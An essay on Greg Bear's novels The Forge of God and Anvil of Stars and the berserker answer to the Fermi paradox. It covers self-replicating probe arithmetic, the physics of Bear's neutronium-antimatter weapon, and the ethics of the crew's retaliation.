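# Greg Bear's The Forge of God and the berserker hypothesis

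## The silent galaxy, self-replicating probes and Bear's two novels

*The Forge of God* (1987) and *Anvil of Stars* (1992) are science fiction novels by the American writer Greg Bear. In the first, self-replicating alien machines destroy Earth. In the second, a crew of young survivors hunts the civilisation that built the machines. The novels dramatise the berserker hypothesis, the idea that the galaxy is silent because self-replicating probes destroy civilisations. The hypothesis is one of many answers to an older puzzle, the Fermi paradox.

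### The Fermi paradox

The Fermi paradox is the conflict between the apparent likelihood of alien civilisations and the absence of any sign of them. It is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked colleagues over lunch in 1950 where everybody was. Ćirković (2009), in *Fermi's Paradox*, credits the Russian rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky with posing it first. The galaxy has roughly 100 billion stars and is about ten billion years old. If even a small fraction of those stars produced a technological species, many of them should have had a head start of millions or billions of years on humanity.

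In *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth*, the astronomer Michael Hart (1975) started from an observation he called "Fact A": no intelligent beings from space are on Earth now. He then calculated how quickly a species could spread through the galaxy. If it sent expeditions to the hundred nearest stars at a tenth of the speed of light, and its colonies later sent out their own, the frontier would cross most of the galaxy in 650,000 years with no pauses between trips. Pauses about as long as the voyages would roughly double that time. Hart thought it would be too great a coincidence for another species to be on its way but not here yet. The first starfaring species would have taken about 10 billion years to appear, and humanity would have had to follow it within two million.

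Hart was equally critical of explanations based on alien psychology or politics, because they have to cover every species at every stage of its history. A preference for spiritual contemplation over travel might explain one species' absence in one century, but its descendants could change their minds, and the preference would not explain the absence of its neighbours. The physicist and novelist David Brin later called this requirement non-exclusivity, meaning that an answer to the Fermi paradox must not depend on every civilisation behaving alike. The killer-machine hypothesis is taken seriously largely because it meets this requirement, since it needs only one civilisation to launch the machines.

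### How a self-replicating probe would work

In his 1980 paper "Extraterrestrial intelligent beings do not exist", the physicist Frank Tipler replaced Hart's colonists with self-replicating probes, spacecraft that build copies of themselves from local material and send them to other stars. They are also called von Neumann probes, after the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out the theory of self-reproducing machines.

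Tipler (2007), in *Intelligent Life in Cosmology*, later restated the scheme. The probe needs a rocket and a computer with human-level intelligence that can copy itself and its programs. It travels to a nearby star, mines asteroids, which are present in almost all star systems, and builds several more probes. Each of these leaves for another star and repeats the process. Because the original civilisation pays only for the first probe or the first few, the scheme removes the most obvious objection to exploring by spacecraft, which is the cost of sending one to every star.

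In *Comparison of Reproducing and Nonreproducing Starprobe Strategies for Galactic Exploration*, Valdes and Freitas found self-replicating probes preferable to ordinary ones for programmes that last more than 10,000 years and search more than a million stars.

The idea is powerful because the number of probes grows exponentially. If each probe makes two copies, the tenth generation has about a thousand probes, the twentieth about a million and the thirtieth about a billion. Generation *n* has 2ⁿ probes, so the 37th has about 1.4 × 10¹¹, roughly one for every star in the galaxy.

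The time needed to fill the whole galaxy depends far more on the speed of the ships than on the rate of copying. A teaching note from the University of Maryland has the number of settled worlds double every 100,000 years, which would put the 37th doubling at 3.7 million years. That calculation ignores distance. Thirty-seven hops of ten light years each reach only 370 light years from home, and the galaxy's disc is some 100,000 light years across. Later generations would find the nearby stars already taken and would have to travel further.

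This is why the published estimates vary so much. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (Wiley, 2011) quotes a range of 4 million to 300 million years from the earlier literature. The upper figure matches Tipler's 1980 estimate, according to the spaceflight site Centauri Dreams. In 2007 Tipler gave 100 million years with existing rockets and a few million at a tenth of light speed.

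The figure for existing rockets looks too low. In Tipler's account, such a probe takes 40,000 years to reach the nearest star, a little over four light years away. At that speed, about one ten-thousandth that of light, crossing the galaxy's disc would take around a billion years. The astronomer Jason Wright's estimate, which Centauri Dreams also reports, is more consistent with this. He estimates that probes as fast as the Voyager spacecraft would reach every star within two billion years. Even that is only a fifth of the galaxy's age, so the correction barely weakens the paradox.

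Wiley also estimated how many probes should be in the solar system now. He multiplied the number of societies that have ever arisen around any star, including colonies (10⁵ to 10¹⁰), by the fraction that launch such probes (at least a tenth), the number of missions each undertakes (one to ten) and the share of the galaxy that each mission reaches (at least a hundredth). The inputs are guesses, but even their lowest values give a hundred probes, and their highest give a hundred billion. Wiley calls this result absurd and uses it to show how serious the problem is.

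The argument also applies beyond our galaxy. In *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, Kipping (2026) modelled the spread of "infections", his term for any self-propagating process that leaves a region without observers. He allowed for the expansion of the universe, which slows any front moving below light speed. With a front that moves at a tenth of light speed, and no launches in the first 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, half the universe would be infected by now if about one galaxy in a million had produced an infection. Infections include both machines that kill and machines that merely use up planets. In either case, the existence of human observers is evidence that such launches are very rare, at least nearby.

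The best-known reply to this argument came from the astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman in 1983. They held that prudent civilisations would never build self-replicating probes, because a copying error might produce a strain that reproduced without limit and consumed the galaxy. They meant this to explain the probes' absence, but such an error is also one way a galaxy could acquire killer machines.

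### The berserker hypothesis

The berserker hypothesis, also called the deadly probes hypothesis, has no single author. It emerged from the debate over Hart and Tipler and shares most of their reasoning. In this scenario, civilisations arise and at least one launches self-replicating probes, but the probes destroy other civilisations, and any survivors are too few or too quiet to notice.

Ćirković distinguishes two versions of the berserker hypothesis. In one, malevolent makers build the probes as weapons. They would have to be among the galaxy's first technological civilisations, since otherwise another civilisation's probes would presumably have reached them first. In the other, the probes begin as harmless explorers, but one develops a random fault and passes it to its offspring, like a mutation. In both versions, the makers have since vanished or gone into hiding. The probes might home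 in on radio signals, which mark a young civilisation, or sweep the galaxy star by star.

Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, finds a motive for the deliberate version in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. Players can learn to cooperate if they meet repeatedly, but civilisations that know nothing of each other and may meet only once don't have that chance. Ellery concludes that the logic of the game imposes a "Berserker strategy" of striking first. A frightened civilisation might reason this way, but the argument is not evidence that any has.

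The accidental version depends on how reliably machines can copy themselves, and Wiley argues that the risk is low. Filling the galaxy would take about 100 billion replications. A human body goes through some 10,000 trillion cell divisions in a lifetime, a hundred thousand times as many, and many people never develop cancer. If probes copied themselves only as reliably as human cells do, their risk of a comparable failure would therefore be about a hundred-thousandth of one person's cancer risk. Engineers could improve on that reliability, and Ellery suggests error-correcting codes and a cap on the number of generations, modelled on the Hayflick limit, the number of times a normal human cell can divide before it stops.

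This is the risk for one mission, but Wiley's own inputs imply between ten thousand and a hundred billion missions over the history of the galaxy. If one person in three develops a cancer, the expected number of runaway missions is then between 0.03 and 300,000. Better engineering would shrink both numbers, perhaps to almost nothing, but every civilisation that launched probes would have to do this, and non-exclusivity means we can't assume that they all would.

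The name comes from the American writer Fred Saberhagen, who borrowed it from the frenzied warriors of Norse legend. His first berserker story, "Fortress Ship", appeared in the magazine *If* in January 1963, according to the SF Encyclopedia's *Berserkers* entry, and he continued the series until 2005. Saberhagen invented the berserkers on the spur of the moment because he needed an enemy for a puzzle story, in which a pilot must convince a machine that a thinking mind is controlling his ship. They are intelligent warships, some as large as asteroids, with bases that can manufacture more of them. A long-dead race, the Builders, made them to exterminate an enemy. The berserkers exterminated that enemy and then the Builders, and have been killing all other life since.

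Saberhagen's machines fall somewhere between the two versions of the hypothesis, because the Builders meant them to kill, but not to kill everyone. They wage open war on all life, including microbes and plants, whereas later killer probes tend to look for technology. The galaxy in the stories is also far from silent. Humans have spread among the stars and met other species, and they fight back with their own fleets. Saberhagen supplied the machine and the name, but later writers used the machine to explain why we see no sign of other civilizations.

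Gregory Benford, a physicist and novelist, was one of them. In *Xenology*, Brin contrasts Saberhagen's berserkers, which he treats as machines a civilisation releases by accident, with Benford's variant, in which a paranoid species deliberately sends out probes to prevent competition. These probes wait for new radio traffic, follow it to its source and bomb the senders.

### Greg Bear and the two novels

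Greg Bear (1951–2022) was born in San Diego and published his first story at 16. By the time *The Forge of God* came out, his novelette "Blood Music" and his story "Tangents" had each won both the Hugo and the Nebula, science fiction's main awards. Locus' *Greg Bear* (2000) lists these prizes and dates the two novels to 1987 and 1992. Bear had close ties to the berserker tradition. His father-in-law, Poul Anderson, and Larry Niven, the model for a character in *The Forge of God*, both wrote for *Berserker Base* (1985), an anthology set in Saberhagen's universe.

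Tor Books published *The Forge of God* in October 1987. It was a finalist for that year's Nebula Award and for the 1988 Hugo and Locus awards. The book follows several people, chiefly the scientist Arthur Gordon, after the discovery of an artificial rock formation in the desert. A dying alien found near it tells them in English that there is bad news. The president of the United States takes the news as final and does nothing useful. A second group of aliens, the Benefactors, uses small spider-like robots to control people and make them gather records, seeds, tissue samples and DNA. The Benefactors' machines defeat the attacking machines, or planet-eaters, in space, but the planet-eaters have already dropped two superdense masses, one of matter and one of antimatter, into Earth's core, and the planet breaks apart. A few thousand people escape. Most of them settle on Mars, which the Benefactors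 make habitable, and some of the young join a ship that will look for the planet-eaters' makers.

*Anvil of Stars* (1992) follows that ship. Its crew are children of the destroyed Earth who have grown up on board and taken their customs from *Peter Pan*. They call the boys Lost Boys, the girls Wendys and their elected leader the Pan. Arthur Gordon's son Martin is Pan at first. The crew is hunting the Killers, the civilisation that built the planet-eaters, under the Benefactors' Law, which condemns the makers of such machines to death. They trace the Killers to a system called Leviathan, which is home to hundreds of intelligent species that the Killers have created, most of them apparently innocent. Martin has doubts about destroying it, but Hans, who succeeds him as Pan, has few, and the crew destroys the system and trillions of its inhabitants. The survivors learn afterwards that the Killers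 were still there and still building planet-eaters, and are relieved to have been right but ashamed that they acted before they knew.

The SF Encyclopedia counts Bear's machines among the descendants of Saberhagen's, and singles them out as deceptive. The same line includes Benford's Galactic Centre novels, which began with *In the Ocean of Night* (1977). Reason's *Horror Stories for Bright People* says their "mechs" started as self-replicating intelligences whose organic builders destroyed themselves, leaving nobody to call them off. Brin's story "Lungfish", collected in 1986, has several factions of machines, only some of them hostile to life. Alastair Reynolds's later *Revelation Space* (2000) opened a series about the Inhibitors, machines with a very long-term plan that may even prove benevolent.

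Bear's Benefactors also have a counterpart in the scientific debate. Sagan and Newman suggested that some civilisations might build probes to prey on other civilisations' probes, which would help explain why none have turned up here. Kipping cites later work by the astronomer Duncan Forgan, who found that such predators would not generally reduce the number of probes by much.

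## How the machines deceive and destroy Earth

### The ships and their stories

*The Forge of God* begins in the summer of 1996. Arthur Gordon, an astrophysicist who once advised the president on science, learns that Europa, a moon of Jupiter slightly smaller than our own, has vanished. Two months later the geologist Edward Shaw finds a cinder cone, a small volcanic hill, in a part of Death Valley where the maps show none. A sick three-eyed creature is lying nearby. Shaw's party reports a crashed Soviet fighter, since nobody would believe the truth over the phone, and the Air Force locks up the creature and everyone who has seen it. Meanwhile a duplicate of Ayers Rock has appeared in the Australian desert, and both formations are disguised spaceships.

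The visitors tell opposite stories. *Self-Reproducing Machines From Another Planet*, a 1987 Los Angeles Times review, describes ellipsoidal robots in Australia that introduce themselves as the advance party of a peaceful galactic federation. The creature in Death Valley says in perfect English that it stowed away on a machine that eats planets and copies itself, and that this machine has already destroyed the creature's home world. Aradia (2019) recounts in a review of *The Forge of God* that the creature came hoping Earth could prepare a defence, but now sees that human technology is too primitive.

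Then the creature dies, and the autopsy shows that it was a robot. The Americans share its story with the Australians, who confront their own visitors with it, and those robots die right away, perhaps by their own doing. Other countries report friendly robots too. Bear wrote before the Soviet Union fell, and the Cold War continues in the novel's 1990s, so the Americans don't know what the Soviets have found.

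Gordon concludes that a single enemy is behind all the ships. According to the plot summary in EBSCO's *The Forge of God/Anvil of Stars*, he thinks the visible ships are ploys to study and confuse humans while the real planet-eaters land elsewhere. By then, the American military has used a nuclear bomb to destroy the Death Valley ship, which was a decoy if Gordon is right.

### What the deception gains

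Bear leaves his characters to guess why machines that can break a planet apart would bother to lie to the people living on it, but caution makes sense for machines that come from far away. Suppose they pick up radio signals from a world a hundred light years off and travel there at a tenth of the speed of light. The signals are a century old when the machines receive them and the voyage takes another thousand years, so their first information about the target is 1,100 years out of date when they arrive. They can look again then, but a decoy might reveal a hidden weapon or ally that observation would miss. By sacrificing one dispensable ship, the planet-eaters learned what the Americans would do to a suspected enemy and how powerful a bomb they could use.

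The decoys also give the machines time. The real attack takes months, and for much of that time the best-informed scientists are arguing about which visitor to believe. The deception doesn't have to last, because even after the investigators learn that the creature was a robot, they can't tell whether they face one faction or two. Publishers Weekly's *The Forge of God* (1987) describes the ambassadors and the bringers of the warning as two separate groups of aliens, which may be what the planet-eaters wanted people to believe. The Los Angeles Times calls the situation "a test with no right answers".

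Other readers think the aliens are foolish. In *Greg Bear - which to read first*, a 2003 Usenet discussion, the critic James Nicoll described the novel as "Earth is threatened by moronic aliens". Another contributor retorted that nobody who had read it properly could describe it that way. William Hyde, who liked the book, conceded that one could question the aliens' sanity and thought Bear should have left out some of his ideas. In *The Force of God*, a 1987 notice that misprints the novel's title, Kirkus Reviews complained that what plotting there was "doesn't add up".

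Nicoll gave no reasons, but Benjamin Kahn, in a Goodreads review of *The Forge of God*, asked why the planet-eaters pick Earth when so many planets are unoccupied, why they build beings to talk to humans and then drop the conversation, and why they object to anyone being saved.

According to Gordon, the machines are there to eliminate potential competitors, so they target an inhabited planet like Earth rather than an empty one. They want no survivors for the same reason, and the sequel justifies this concern when survivors come after the Killers.

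The conversation is harder to explain, because the creature in Death Valley told the truth about the attack. A cautious enemy would surely have sent only the friendly robots. The warning did the planet-eaters no harm and helped to paralyse the president, but they could hardly have counted on that. The critics have a point that the contradictory messages work better as a mystery for the reader than as a military plan.

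### The weapons

While the governments argue, an object plunges from space into Earth's core, and oceanographers in the Atlantic record strange seismic readings after something flies overhead. A second object follows. One is made of neutronium, hypothetical matter as dense as a neutron star, and the other of antineutronium, its antimatter counterpart. They circle inside the planet until they meet and annihilate each other. Nuclear explosions also break the crust along its faults. Steinn Sigurdsson, an astrophysicist, called the novel the most comprehensive account of "how to really destroy the Earth if you're evil invading aliens" in the Usenet thread.

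The main obstacle to destroying a planet is gravity. As the rocket scientist Nathan Bergey explains in *Blowing Up Planets*, if you only break Earth into pieces, they will fall back together. To destroy it, you have to throw the pieces apart fast enough that they never return. The strength of the rock hardly matters by comparison. By Bergey's rough estimate, melting the crust would take less than a thousandth of the energy needed to overcome gravity.

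That energy is the gravitational binding energy. To calculate it, imagine peeling the planet away in thin shells. Removing a shell of mass *dm* from a sphere of mass *m* and radius *r* takes an energy of *Gm dm/r*, where *G* is the gravitational constant. If the density is the same throughout, *m* is proportional to *r*³, and adding up all the shells gives

E = 3GM²/5R

where *M* is the planet's full mass and *R* its full radius. For Earth, with a mass of 5.97 × 10²⁴ kg and a radius of 6.37 × 10⁶ m, the result is about 2.2 × 10³² joules. Earth's core is denser than its outer layers, which makes the true figure roughly a tenth higher. Scientific American's *How Much Energy Would It Take to Blow Earth to Smithereens?* compares the total with a sixtieth of what the Sun gives out in a year, or about six days of sunlight in all directions.

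When matter meets antimatter, the mass of both turns into energy at a rate of *c*², or 9 × 10¹⁶ joules per kilogram. Matching Earth's binding energy would therefore take 2.5 × 10¹⁵ kg of material, half of it antimatter, which is about the mass of a rocky asteroid 12 km across. In Inverse's *How Much Power Would the Death Star Need*, the astrophysicist Michael Shara similarly estimated that instantly mixing 10¹⁵ kg of matter with as much antimatter at the core would blow Earth apart within minutes.

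At a neutron-star density of 4 × 10¹⁷ kg per cubic metre, each half of the weapon would be a ball about 18 cm across. *Equation of state of dense matter and the minimum mass of cold neutron stars* gives the density of ordinary nuclear matter as 2.7 × 10¹⁷ kg per cubic metre. At that density, each ball would be 21 cm across, slightly smaller than a football.

These sizes are right only if every joule goes into pushing the planet apart, and some of the energy would certainly be wasted. Bergey allows for an efficiency of only 10 per cent, which would require ten times the mass. But a ball's volume grows with the cube of its width, so each half would still be only 39 cm across. Bear's weapon could therefore comfortably supply the energy needed.

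A ball of neutronium would not hold together. In a neutron star, the weight of the layers above squeezes the neutrons, which resist being packed any closer. Astronomy's *What would happen if a tablespoonful of a neutron star was brought to Earth?* (2018) compares removing a spoonful to opening a shaken can of soda. The pressure is still there but the weight containing it is gone, so the material explodes.

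A neutron star needs at least 0.09 times the mass of the Sun to avoid this fate, according to *Theoretical constraints on properties of low-mass neutron stars* (2016). That is about 1.8 × 10²⁹ kg, more than a hundred trillion times the mass of either ball. Bear's aliens must have some way of binding matter that is unknown to physicists. The sequel gives them another such technology, a ship built largely of "fake matter".

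If the balls did hold together, their path through the planet would be much as Bear describes. The astrophysicist Matthew Duez told Ask Dr. Universe (2025) that a baseball-sized piece of neutron star placed on the ground would fall almost freely through the rock. It would swing back and forth past the centre, slowly gathering rock, until it came to rest in the core. If it were pushed sideways, it would orbit the centre instead.

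But friction alone would take decades to stop the two balls, and the novel's action is over by 1997. On a pass through the whole planet, an 18 cm ball runs into about 1.8 million tonnes of rock, only around a millionth of its own mass. The planet-eaters would therefore have to aim the balls at each other or steer them.

The antimatter ball would also annihilate with ordinary rock as readily as with neutronium. If it consumed all the rock in its way, a single 42-minute pass would release about 3 × 10²⁶ joules, 1.5 billion times the energy of the largest bomb ever tested, the Soviet Union's 50-megaton device of 1961. In practice the blast would push rock away from the ball and slow the reaction, but Earth's surface would probably be in ruins long before the two balls met. So the antineutronium needs a shield as well as something to bind it.

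This also means the neutronium isn't strictly necessary, since Earth could supply the matter. The second ball makes the reaction faster by packing all the matter it needs into one small space. Even then, the first contact might blow the balls apart before their interiors could mix.

The explosions along the faults supply almost none of the energy needed to pull Earth apart. A million 50-megaton bombs would provide about a billionth of it. They could wreck the surface and kill most of the people on it, but the energy that breaks up the planet comes from the core.

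### Turning a planet into machines

The planet-eaters break the whole planet open because they also use its material to build copies of themselves. They could kill its people by destroying only the surface, but most of the material is normally out of reach under thousands of kilometres of rock.

Breaking up Earth for its material would take a lot of energy, but the idea is not absurd. Earth's gravitational binding energy is about 38 million joules per kilogram, somewhat less than a kilogram of petrol releases when burned. For a rocky asteroid 10 km across, the same formula gives only about 11 joules per kilogram. A machine whose only goal was to reproduce would therefore mine asteroids, as Tipler's probes do. The asteroid belt has less than a thousandth of Earth's mass, but that is still far more than a few probes would need. Breaking up a planet makes sense only for a machine that aims to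 kill the inhabitants anyway and can use the wreckage afterwards.

Raw material wouldn't limit the planet-eaters' numbers either, since Earth has enough mass for more than two billion pairs of neutronium and antineutronium balls. But large stocks of antimatter don't occur in nature, so the machines would have to make it, which takes at least as much energy as it later releases. For each planet they destroyed, they would first have to collect as much energy as the Sun puts out in about a week. Bear's planet-eaters presumably never use Earth's remains, since the Benefactors defeat them in space.

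### The rescue and the human response

The Benefactors arrive too late to save the planet. Their spider-like robots bite Gordon and Trevor Hicks, a British science fiction writer who had uncovered the secret in Death Valley. Through the bites, the two men learn about an alliance of civilisations that has been fighting the planet-eaters. The Benefactors are secretly building ships to carry away a small number of people. The planet-eaters find one and blow it up, killing Hicks, while Gordon and his son Martin escape on another. The rescuers are as hard to question as the attackers. They decide who leaves, and humans see little of the war that determines what happens to them.

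The president, meanwhile, has given up. When he asked the creature in Death Valley whether it believed in God, it replied, "I believe in punishment." He takes this to mean that the biblical end of days has come. After winning a second term, he tells the public this, calls for prayers to the "Forge of God" and forbids any counterstrike. According to Kirkus Reviews, he thinks the planet-eaters are angels. Some military men plot to blow up the ships anyway, but this makes no difference to Earth's fate.

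Many readers found this helplessness frustrating. Kahn wanted the characters to at least try to resist, and Kirkus Reviews objected to a cast with little or no control over events. But Bear seems to have intended it. The Los Angeles Times borrows a distinction from Tappan King, the editor of *Twilight Zone* magazine, between "Man With a Plan" stories, in which the hero works through a problem, and "Straw in the Wind" stories, in which the characters face something far beyond their power. Science fiction built on real science usually takes the first form, but Bear chose the second. In *End of days*, Andy Johnson (2024) thinks the novel sets out to disturb its readers, but he finds some comfort in what its characters hold on to when everything else is lost.

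Aradia also reads it as a book about how people die when they know they are going to. Gordon's friend Harry Feinman, who helped him study the creature, dies of cancer before the end. Shaw goes alone to Yosemite and watches from solid rock until the ground breaks up beneath him. The Benefactors have Gordon and his son watch too, from space, so that they will be ready to join the revenge.

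## Anvil of Stars and the danger of building self-replicating weapons

### The Law and the hunt

Martin Gordon was a boy when the Benefactors had him watch Earth break up. In *Anvil of Stars* he is nearly an adult and leads 85 other young people aboard the *Dawn Treader*. The Benefactors built this warship partly from "fragments of the Earth's corpse", a phrase quoted in Publishers Weekly's *Anvil of Stars* (1992). Three hundred years have passed, according to Curled Up With Good Book's *Anvil of Stars*, but the crew slept through much of that time and travelled at nearly the speed of light, which slows ageing.

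The mission's authority is the Law, which demands the destruction of "all intelligences responsible for or associated with the manufacture of" destructive machines that copy themselves. Kirkus Reviews' *Anvil of Stars* explains that the victims must carry out the sentence. The Benefactors supply the ship and a staff of robots, which the crew call moms. Aradia's *Anvil of Stars* (2019) notes that the moms provide the tools for the mission but otherwise stay out of it, even when the crew turn violent among themselves. Nobody tells the crew who the Benefactors are or where they live, which the crew suspect is a precaution in case humans become killers too.

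The Law is worded very broadly. "Responsible for" covers whoever ordered, designed or built the machines, but "associated with" could include suppliers, allies, descendants or even neighbours. It also doesn't require intent, so a civilisation whose harmless exploration probes mutated into killers might be as guilty as one that set out to build a weapon.

The first suspect is a planetary system called Wormwood. Martin worries that it may be innocent but orders a strike, and Wormwood turns out to be a decoy and a trap. The enemy retaliates with antimatter, and the ship escapes only because Theresa, whom Martin loves, sacrifices herself. Martin steps down, and the more ruthless Hans takes over.

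Hans finds a second suspect, Leviathan. By now the Brothers, aliens who are also victims of the Killers, have joined the hunt in their own ship. Each Brother is a cluster of snakelike creatures that think together. They are gentler than the humans and have even more scruples than Martin. The people of Leviathan are likeable, insist that they have done nothing and plead for peace. Hans launches a surprise attack while Martin is visiting them. With his companions in danger, Martin stops asking whether the mission is right and finds a way to dissolve Leviathan's defences by thought, which allows Hans to destroy the planets.

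According to EBSCO, the crew find and destroy thousands of "hatchling" planet-eaters inside the system. The Killers had been there all along. The people who pleaded for peace were sincere, but the Killers had designed them as decoys without telling them.

### Tracing a weapon to its makers

Investigators can often trace an ordinary missile from its flight path or its parts, but a self-replicating machine is much harder to trace. Its parent built it from material in the last star system on the route, so its metal has that system's chemical fingerprint, and its flight path leads back only to the parent. To find the original makers, investigators would have to work back through every earlier stop, and machines that destroy planets leave little but rubble. Only the design comes from the original makers, and a clever enemy could disguise it.

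The trail may also be very old. If the machines spread at a tenth of the speed of light and the makers live a thousand light years away, the first machine left home at least 10,000 years ago, about twice as long as humans have had writing. Wiley points out that self-replicating probes can continue their mission after the society that sent them has died. The pursuers might find nobody, or find people who had never heard of the machines. Aradia raises the awkward possibilities that the makers have sworn off what they did, or that their successors had no part in it. Either way, the pursuers may be unable to tell whether they are hearing the truth.

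Wormwood and Leviathan make the problem worse in opposite ways. Wormwood was a decoy meant to look guilty, and evidence of guilt is worth less when the enemy is known to plant it. The people Martin met at Leviathan were innocent, but that didn't show that everyone there was. Even a perfect lie detector would have cleared them, because they believed what they said. Only the factory itself could have settled the matter, and the crew didn't find it in time.

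### Whether the crew were right

Leviathan was home to trillions of people, and whether the Law condemned them depends on how you read "associated with". They lived alongside the makers, who had created them. On a broad reading that is enough to condemn them, since the Law doesn't require them to have known anything. On a narrow reading they were the makers' last victims, created to deter any attacker unwilling to kill innocent people.

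The best argument for the attack is that the factory was real and would have gone on killing. Another is that if a guilty civilisation could protect itself by living among innocent neighbours, every maker of such weapons would do the same. The Killers were also so far ahead in technology that the crew might never have had another chance.

One could try to settle the question by counting lives. Let *p* be the probability that Leviathan hides a factory, *D* the number of people who die if the crew destroy it, and *S* the number elsewhere whom this would save if the factory exists. The attack saves more lives than it costs, on average, when

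pS > D

Suppose that a thousand new planet-eaters would each destroy one world with Earth's 1997 population of about 5.9 billion. Then *S* is 5.9 trillion, and if *D* is 3 trillion, the crew need to be about 51 per cent sure. But planet-eaters reproduce, and if *S* also includes the worlds that their descendants would destroy, it can become so large that a one per cent suspicion is enough. There is good reason to distrust this calculation, because it would then justify destroying almost any system that looked slightly suspicious.

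It also overstates what the attack could achieve. Destroying the makers does not stop the machines they have already launched, each of which can build more. Deterrence is doubtful too, because it only works on those who know about the Law, and humanity had never heard of it before the planet-eaters came. The Killers evidently did expect pursuers, but they hid better instead of stopping.

The timing of the attack is hardest to defend. Hans struck during a peaceful visit, before anyone had found the factory. The mistake at Wormwood was to attack on evidence that the enemy had faked, which is surely an argument for checking more carefully the second time. That counts against seeing Hans's ruthlessness as a lesson learned from Wormwood, even though EBSCO suggests that Martin missed the trap there because his moral worries preoccupied him.

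The hatchlings are evidence that there was a legitimate target at Leviathan, but Hans would have attacked even if there had been no factory, so they don't prove that the crew chose well. Bear makes the crew right about the Killers but leaves open whether they should have acted. Publishers Weekly considers the morality of "eye for an eye" revenge the book's main question, and Kirkus Reviews found the moral tone of the ending "highly ambiguous".

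### Would prudent civilisations refuse?

The Law punishes makers after the event, whereas Sagan and Newman expected any civilisation able to build self-replicating probes to have the sense not to. Wiley explains that they feared a runaway strain might consume the galaxy, and also that a mutated probe might come back and wipe out its makers. According to Centauri Dreams, they thought that building such probes would be suicidal and that we would reach the same conclusion once we had the technology.

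Ellery reports an estimate that runaway probes would consume the galaxy within about 150 generations. The arithmetic is reasonable if nothing slows the copying. Starting from a single one-tonne machine and doubling in number every generation, the probes would outweigh all the stars in the galaxy (roughly 10⁴¹ kg) after 127 generations.

The usual reply, known as non-exclusivity, is that it takes only one civilisation to build the machines. According to Wiley, common estimates of how many civilisations have ever arisen in the galaxy almost never fall below 10,000. If each of 10,000 civilisations independently had a 99.9 per cent chance of refraining, the chance that all of them refrained would be 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 22,000. For at least even odds that none of them built the machines, each civilisation's chance of building them could be no higher than about one in 14,000.

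This calculation assumes that civilisations decide independently, and an enforced ban would change that. Two readers who commented on Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026) described something close to Bear's Law. One thought that neighbours would quickly exterminate any species reckless enough to consider self-replicating probes, "and rightly so". The other imagined a cautious civilisation that builds anti-berserkers to destroy both the probes and their makers. Such a police force would solve the problem of the one exception, but it would have to be almost everywhere, and the Benefactors reached Earth too late. It might also need to be self-replicating and destructive, in which case its makers would be breaking the Law.

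Some authors think a civilisation could have the benefits of replication without the danger. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, predicts that advanced civilisations guided by artificial intelligence will spread through slow, auditable replication, because the AI will regard uncontrolled copying as a major risk. Each probe makes two or three others, and the home civilisation keeps the power to shut any of them down. This control seems workable within about a hundred light years. But a shutdown order to a probe 50,000 light years away takes 50,000 years to arrive, and a probe that has gone wrong may not obey it.

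### What copying errors would do

A harmless probe might become a killer just by losing one rule. Suppose its instructions are to mine asteroids, avoid inhabited worlds and stop after making a few copies of itself. If an error deletes the rule about inhabited worlds, the probe can start dismantling them with the equipment it already has. If an error deletes the limit on copying, its descendants will soon outnumber the normal probes. Most random errors would break the machine, but the few that left it working and made it copy faster would spread, as mutations do in a cancer.

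Tipler's answer to this, in the paper that Sagan and Newman were attacking, was that engineers can design a probe so that any mutated copy fails to start. Wiley suggests that a checksum might be enough. The new machine would calculate this number from its whole program and compare it with a stored value before switching on. A random error goes undetected by a 64-bit checksum about once in 2⁶⁴ (1.8 × 10¹⁹) times. Even if every one of the 100 billion replications in a galaxy-wide mission contained an error, the chance that any got through would be around one in 200 million. The checking mechanism is the weak point, since an error there could let all other errors through. A checksum also can't catch the designers' own mistakes.

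Wiley also argues that an advanced probe would be at least as intelligent as a human and would notice if its offspring were dangerous. If we can't imagine a group of "brilliant and wise humans" turning into a cancer as they explore the galaxy, he says, we shouldn't expect it of probes. But by calling them "wise", he assumes most of what he needs to prove. A probe that can judge its offspring can also change its own aims, without any copying error. The crew of the *Dawn Treader* are intelligent explorers who set out to do justice, and they kill trillions of people.

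Errors might also make the machines die out. In *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, Kowald (2016) examines faults in manufacturing rather than in software. The machines that cut, weld and weigh the parts of a new probe are never perfectly accurate. They also make the machines that will build the next probe, so inaccuracies can accumulate even if the program stays intact. Biologists studied the same problem in ribosomes, which make the proteins in living cells, including those in new ribosomes. Below a critical accuracy, each generation is worse than the last until production collapses, which biologists call an error catastrophe. Above it, the error rate stabilizes and copying can continue indefinitely, as it normally does in cells.

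Kowald illustrates the idea with what he calls a toy model. The condition of a probe after *n* generations is

S(n) = qⁿ

where *q* is the share of its function that survives each copying. The time it takes to build the next probe is

T(n) = k / (S(n) − S_d)

where *k* sets the overall speed and *S_d* is the condition at which building stops altogether. Kowald assumes a loss of 5 per cent per generation (*q* = 0.95), a breakdown at 10 per cent of full function, stars five light years apart and a speed of a hundredth that of light. The probes cover the first 100 light years in 29,000 years but need another 114,000 for the next 100. After 45 generations they can no longer reproduce, so they never get beyond 225 light years.

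The result depends heavily on the 5 per cent loss. With a loss of 1 per cent, the same equations allow 229 generations and a reach of more than 1,100 light years. With a loss of 0.01 per cent, the probes could cross the galaxy in roughly 60 million years. The model therefore shows how a lineage could fail without establishing that it would.

Kowald accepts that a probe accurate enough to reproduce forever is possible, but he argues mainly that nobody has a reason to build one. Extra precision takes time and equipment, and the engineers will be dead long before distant probes report back. Even without errors, his probes need 40,000 years to reach a star 200 light years away, while he thinks a few thousand years is a generous upper limit for an individual's lifespan. He also considers distant stars less of a military threat. His argument is plausible for explorers, but it has to hold for every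 civilisation, and one that wants to eliminate all future rivals has a reason to want machines that never wear out.

Ellery replies that engineers can prevent both kinds of failure, using error-correcting codes to protect the instructions and precise measurement and calibration to maintain the quality of the manufacturing. Measurement and calibration matter more here, because error-correcting codes can't fix a worn tool. Calibration could work if each generation checked its instruments against something that never changes, such as the wavelength of light from a particular atom, instead of copying its parent's gauges. Ellery's technical argument is stronger, but he doesn't really answer Kowald's point about motive.

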